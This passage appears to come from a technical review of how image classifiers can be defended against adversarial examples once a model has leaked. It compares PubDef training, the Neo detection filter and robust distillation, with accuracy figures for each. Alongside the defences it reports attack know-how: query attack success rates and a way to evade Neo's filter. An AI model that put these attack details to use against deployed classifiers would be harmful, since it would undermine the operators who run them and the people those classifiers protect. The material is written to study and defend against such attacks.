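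Finally, the attacker can query the new model directly instead of relying on transfer. The Square attack reduced the accuracy of Sitawarin and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 36.6% after 100 queries per picture and to 0.2% after 1,000. On ImageNet the figures were 49.9% and 17.9%. Square uses the model's probabilities, but hiding them isn't enough. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted label, and after 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10 it needed an average L∞ change of 0.028, or about 7 brightness levels out of 255.

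Operators can make attacks that rely on repeated queries slower and riskier for the attacker. *2. Input threats*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends logging how people use a model and watching for high query rates and suspicious series of inputs. Operators can also add random noise to the process. With a noise level of 0.02, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 66.2% accuracy after 1,000 Square queries, compared with 0.2% without noise, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 96.3% to 89.2%. An attacker who repeats each query and averages the answers might undo some of that gain.

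### Training against known sources

If the main danger is attacks transferred from models the operator can also download, the operator can train the deployed model on adversarial examples made with those models. Sitawarin and colleagues model this as a game in which the attacker picks a source model and an attack, and the defender picks a network. In a small version with four source models and the PGD attack, they trained four networks, each against one source. If both sides choose optimally among these options, the defender's expected accuracy is 73.0%. A single network trained against all four sources reached between 90.4% and 96.3%, depending on the source used in the attack.

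Their full method, PubDef, is based on the observation that how a public model was trained affects its adversarial examples more than its architecture does. For CIFAR-10, they chose one ordinary model, one adversarially trained against L∞ changes, one against L2 changes, and one trained to handle corrupted images. They generated PGD examples on these four models in advance, then trained a new network on those examples and the unaltered images.

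The table compares the result with an ordinary network and with the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. All figures are accuracies.

| Network | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, best transfer attack | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, best transfer attack | ImageNet, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 80.4% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
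| Adversarially trained | 85.3% | 68.8% | 67.3% | 63.0% | 36.2% | 57.6% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 8.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% | 32.3% |

PubDef barely reduces accuracy on ordinary images and resists transferred examples far better than adversarial training does. But an attack using 1,000 queries nearly defeats it on CIFAR-10, and a white-box PGD attack with enough steps reduces its accuracy to 0%. The training has moved the decision boundary away from the images in the directions that transferred examples usually take, but left it close to them in other directions.

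The protection extends beyond the examples used in training. PubDef's accuracy under the best of all 264 attacks was only 1.7 points lower on CIFAR-10, and 7.6 points lower on ImageNet, than under the four attacks it had trained on. Accuracy drops further when training omits one kind of source model. Leaving out the L2 model lowered accuracy under the best transfer attack from 88.6% to 60.1%, and leaving out the corruption-trained model lowered it to 56.9%. An operator could therefore lose much of the protection by overlooking a kind of model that an attacker uses.

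Sitawarin and colleagues also tried to make a network's gradients differ from those of the public models. They adapted a method called TRS, which penalises both the alignment between networks' gradients and the size of those gradients, and used it to train one new network while keeping the public models fixed. The new network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.1% on unaltered pictures and 49.9% under the best transfer attack. The second figure is lower than adversarial training's and much lower than PubDef's. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a smoothed target can be very poorly aligned with a source and still misclassify adversarial examples made on that source.

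PubDef also takes less time to train than an adversarially trained network, because its adversarial examples don't depend on the network being trained, so the operator makes them only once. If one pass of adversarial training through the data takes time T, Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that N passes of PubDef take about 16T + 0.2NT. For 50 passes, that is 26T, compared with 50T for adversarial training. For the 200 passes they used on CIFAR-10, it would be 56T, compared with 200T.

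They assume that the attacker can't train a model or make many queries, and they didn't test a leaked original. An operator whose model has leaked could add the leaked model to the sources used in training. This seems a natural extension, but the operator would still need other ways to stop attackers from training substitutes or making many queries.

Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 17 on ImageNet, but the defender doesn't have to guess which source model the attacker will use. Djilani found that the most advanced black-box attacks struggle even against simple adversarially trained models, and that models optimised against strong white-box attacks such as AutoAttack also resist black-box attacks better. However, if an adversarially trained model leaks, attackers gain a good source model for attacking other models. *Defense That Attacks* recommends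 that robustness tests measure both how well a model resists adversarial examples from other models and how well its own transfer to them.

### Filtering examples made on the leaked model

Since retraining couldn't stop most transferred examples, Shan and colleagues built a system called Neo that tries to recognise them. The operator keeps the leaked model and runs each incoming picture through both versions. Neo takes the label that the new model predicts, computes the cross-entropy loss for that label on each version, and subtracts the old model's loss from the new one's:

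Δ(x) = L_new(x) − L_leaked(x)

An ordinary picture gives a similar loss on the leaked model and its replacement, but an adversarial example crafted on the leaked model usually gives a higher loss on the replacement. Neo subtracts the leaked model's loss from the replacement's and rejects the picture if the difference, Δ, exceeds a threshold that the operator sets using ordinary pictures. If the leaked model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.999 and the replacement gives it 0.4, for example, Δ is about 0.92. On CIFAR-10, Δ stayed below about 0.5 for ordinary pictures and averaged 1.62 for PGD examples.

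With a threshold that wrongly rejects 5% of ordinary pictures, the filter caught at least 99.3% of adversarial examples on every task after a single leak. At the 86.6% transfer rate, roughly 0.6% of attacks would get through. With a threshold that wrongly rejects only 1% of ordinary pictures, the filter still caught at least 98.9%. Neo's versions were at most 0.7 percentage points less accurate than standard models, not counting the ordinary pictures that the filter rejects.

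Shan and colleagues found that Neo survived more leaks when the attacker used a larger perturbation limit or more steps, so stronger attacks were easier to catch. The linear model of transfer predicts the opposite, because a large enough perturbation would make both the leaked model and its replacement confident in the wrong class and bring Δ close to zero. The attacker's extra effort must instead mostly exploit details of the leaked model that its replacement doesn't share.

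An attacker who knows about the filter can aim for examples that fit the leaked model less closely. In one test, the attacker looked for pictures whose loss on the leaked model was higher by an amount equal to the filter's threshold. Fewer than 36% of these transferred, but the filter missed 37% of those that did. By these figures, up to about 13% of attempts would succeed, about twenty times the rate for the standard attacks.

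The filter catches fewer attacks as more versions of the model leak. An attacker with seven leaked CIFAR-10 versions can attack all of them at once, which lowers the share that the filter catches to 81%. Shan and colleagues consider a model recovered as long as attacks succeed no more than 20% of the time. By that standard, Neo withstood between 7 and 11 leaks on average, depending on the task and the attack. Existing methods of training dissimilar networks, which they adapted for the same purpose, withstood fewer than two. The 20% limit is generous, though. An attacker who can try five times would expect to succeed once, which might be unacceptable for a door that opens by face recognition.

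Neo also slows classification with each leak, because every image has to pass through every leaked version. After seven leaks, the time per image rose from 5 to 35 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 and from 13 to 91 on ImageNet. The old versions also stay on the server, where the next intruder would find them.

Heavy label smoothing would be hard to combine with this filter. A replacement smoothed at α = 0.9 is trained towards 19% confidence, so its loss on an ordinary picture would be about 1.66, while the leaked model's loss would be close to zero. That difference is as large as the one Neo uses to recognise PGD examples. The operator could raise the threshold, but that would leave little room above it for detecting adversarial examples.

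### Soft labels from a robust teacher

Distillation can produce a robust network if the teacher is robust. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) distilled several CIFAR-10 teachers using only unaltered images, then attacked the students with 20 steps of PGD. The table shows accuracies. MobileNetV2 is a small network for devices with little computing power, and WideResNet is a large one.

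| Teacher | Teacher under attack | Student | Student, unaltered | Student under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet18 | 0.0% | ResNet18 | 94.92% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet18 | 44.46% | ResNet18 | 76.13% | 40.13% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet18 | 44.46% | MobileNetV2 | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet | 45.75% | MobileNetV2 | 92.49% | 5.46% |
| WideResNet trained with TRADES | 56.61% | MobileNetV2 | 85.6% | 21.69% |

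The setup in the first row is close to defensive distillation because the teacher and student share an architecture and the temperature was 30. It differs in that the teacher was trained in the ordinary way, as in Soll and colleagues' experiments. Students trained on an ordinary teacher's soft labels gained no robustness, but the same kind of student trained on a robust teacher's soft labels gained most of that teacher's robustness.

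However, robustness does not transfer reliably. The adversarially trained WideResNet was slightly more robust than the ResNet18 but passed on far less robustness to its student. On CIFAR-100, a similar teacher had 28.36% accuracy under attack, while its student had 1.30%. The better results also need a stricter test, because adversarially trained teachers tend to give soft outputs. Some of the 40% may therefore be due to masking of the kind that 20-step PGD missed in Fu and colleagues' smoothed network.

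Goldblum and colleagues got better results by adding adversarial examples to the distillation. In their method, ARD, an attack alters each picture to raise the student's loss, and the student learns to give the altered picture the probabilities that the teacher gives the original. A MobileNetV2 trained this way from the ResNet18 teacher had 50.22% accuracy under attack, more than the teacher. ARD takes more computation, because the operator has to craft adversarial examples for the student as well as train a robust teacher. It suits an operator who needs a small model, since the WideResNet has 20 times as many parameters as the MobileNetV2.

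Later methods change how much the student relies on the teacher. According to the survey in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023), RSLAD and AdaAD also use the teacher to craft the adversarial examples, while IAD estimates how much the student should rely on the teacher. The paper's own method trains the student on the teacher's gradients as well as its outputs.

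A more robust teacher can still make the student less robust. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace this to pictures that the student can't learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks with six methods of adversarial training and distillation, and all 60 failed on the same 5,217 training pictures. For a larger WideResNet, the number was 1,559. If the teacher is confident about such a picture, the student can match it only by memorising irrelevant noise, which makes it less robust on new pictures. The student has less pressure to memorise when the teacher is uncertain.

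Lee and Chung prove this for a simplified two-layer network that can't detect one of the features its teacher uses, and they report consistent results from experiments on real images. Soft labels can help here, depending on which labels are soft. Uniform label smoothing makes every label equally uncertain, including those the student could easily learn.

### How the two original methods stand now

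Researchers no longer treat defensive distillation as a source of robustness. Goldblum and colleagues describe it as broken. Lee and Chung call adversarial training the most effective empirical defence. RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and restricts which models it admits to keep out defences that only obstruct gradients, such as networks that owe their scores to saturated outputs.

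Practical guidance still lists distillation as a defence. HEART's *How to Create Defenses*, a tutorial for a software library, calls adversarial training the "gold standard" but also includes defensive distillation. CIRCL's *mitre atlas course of action*, which reproduces mitigations from MITRE's *ATlAS* (2020), a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems, suggests "adversarial training or network distillation" for hardening a model. MITRE revised the catalogue in 2026, so the current wording may differ. "Network distillation" could mean distillation from a robust teacher or the 2016 defence, which would give an operator very little protection. Guidance distributed by EXIN, an IT certification body, lists "adversarial robust distillation" separately from adversarial training among its controls against adversarial examples.

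When the US standards institute NIST announced its taxonomy of attacks that mislead AI systems, it warned that developers have no foolproof defence against them. The 2025 edition of the taxonomy is Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

Label smoothing is still used for its original purposes, reducing overfitting and bringing a network's confidence closer to its accuracy. Some researchers also still use it for security, as in the Android malware detector of *DeepTrust* (2025), or add it to adversarial training. An operator who smooths labels to improve accuracy should test the retrained model with examples crafted on the old model and on other public models, not just with a short PGD attack.
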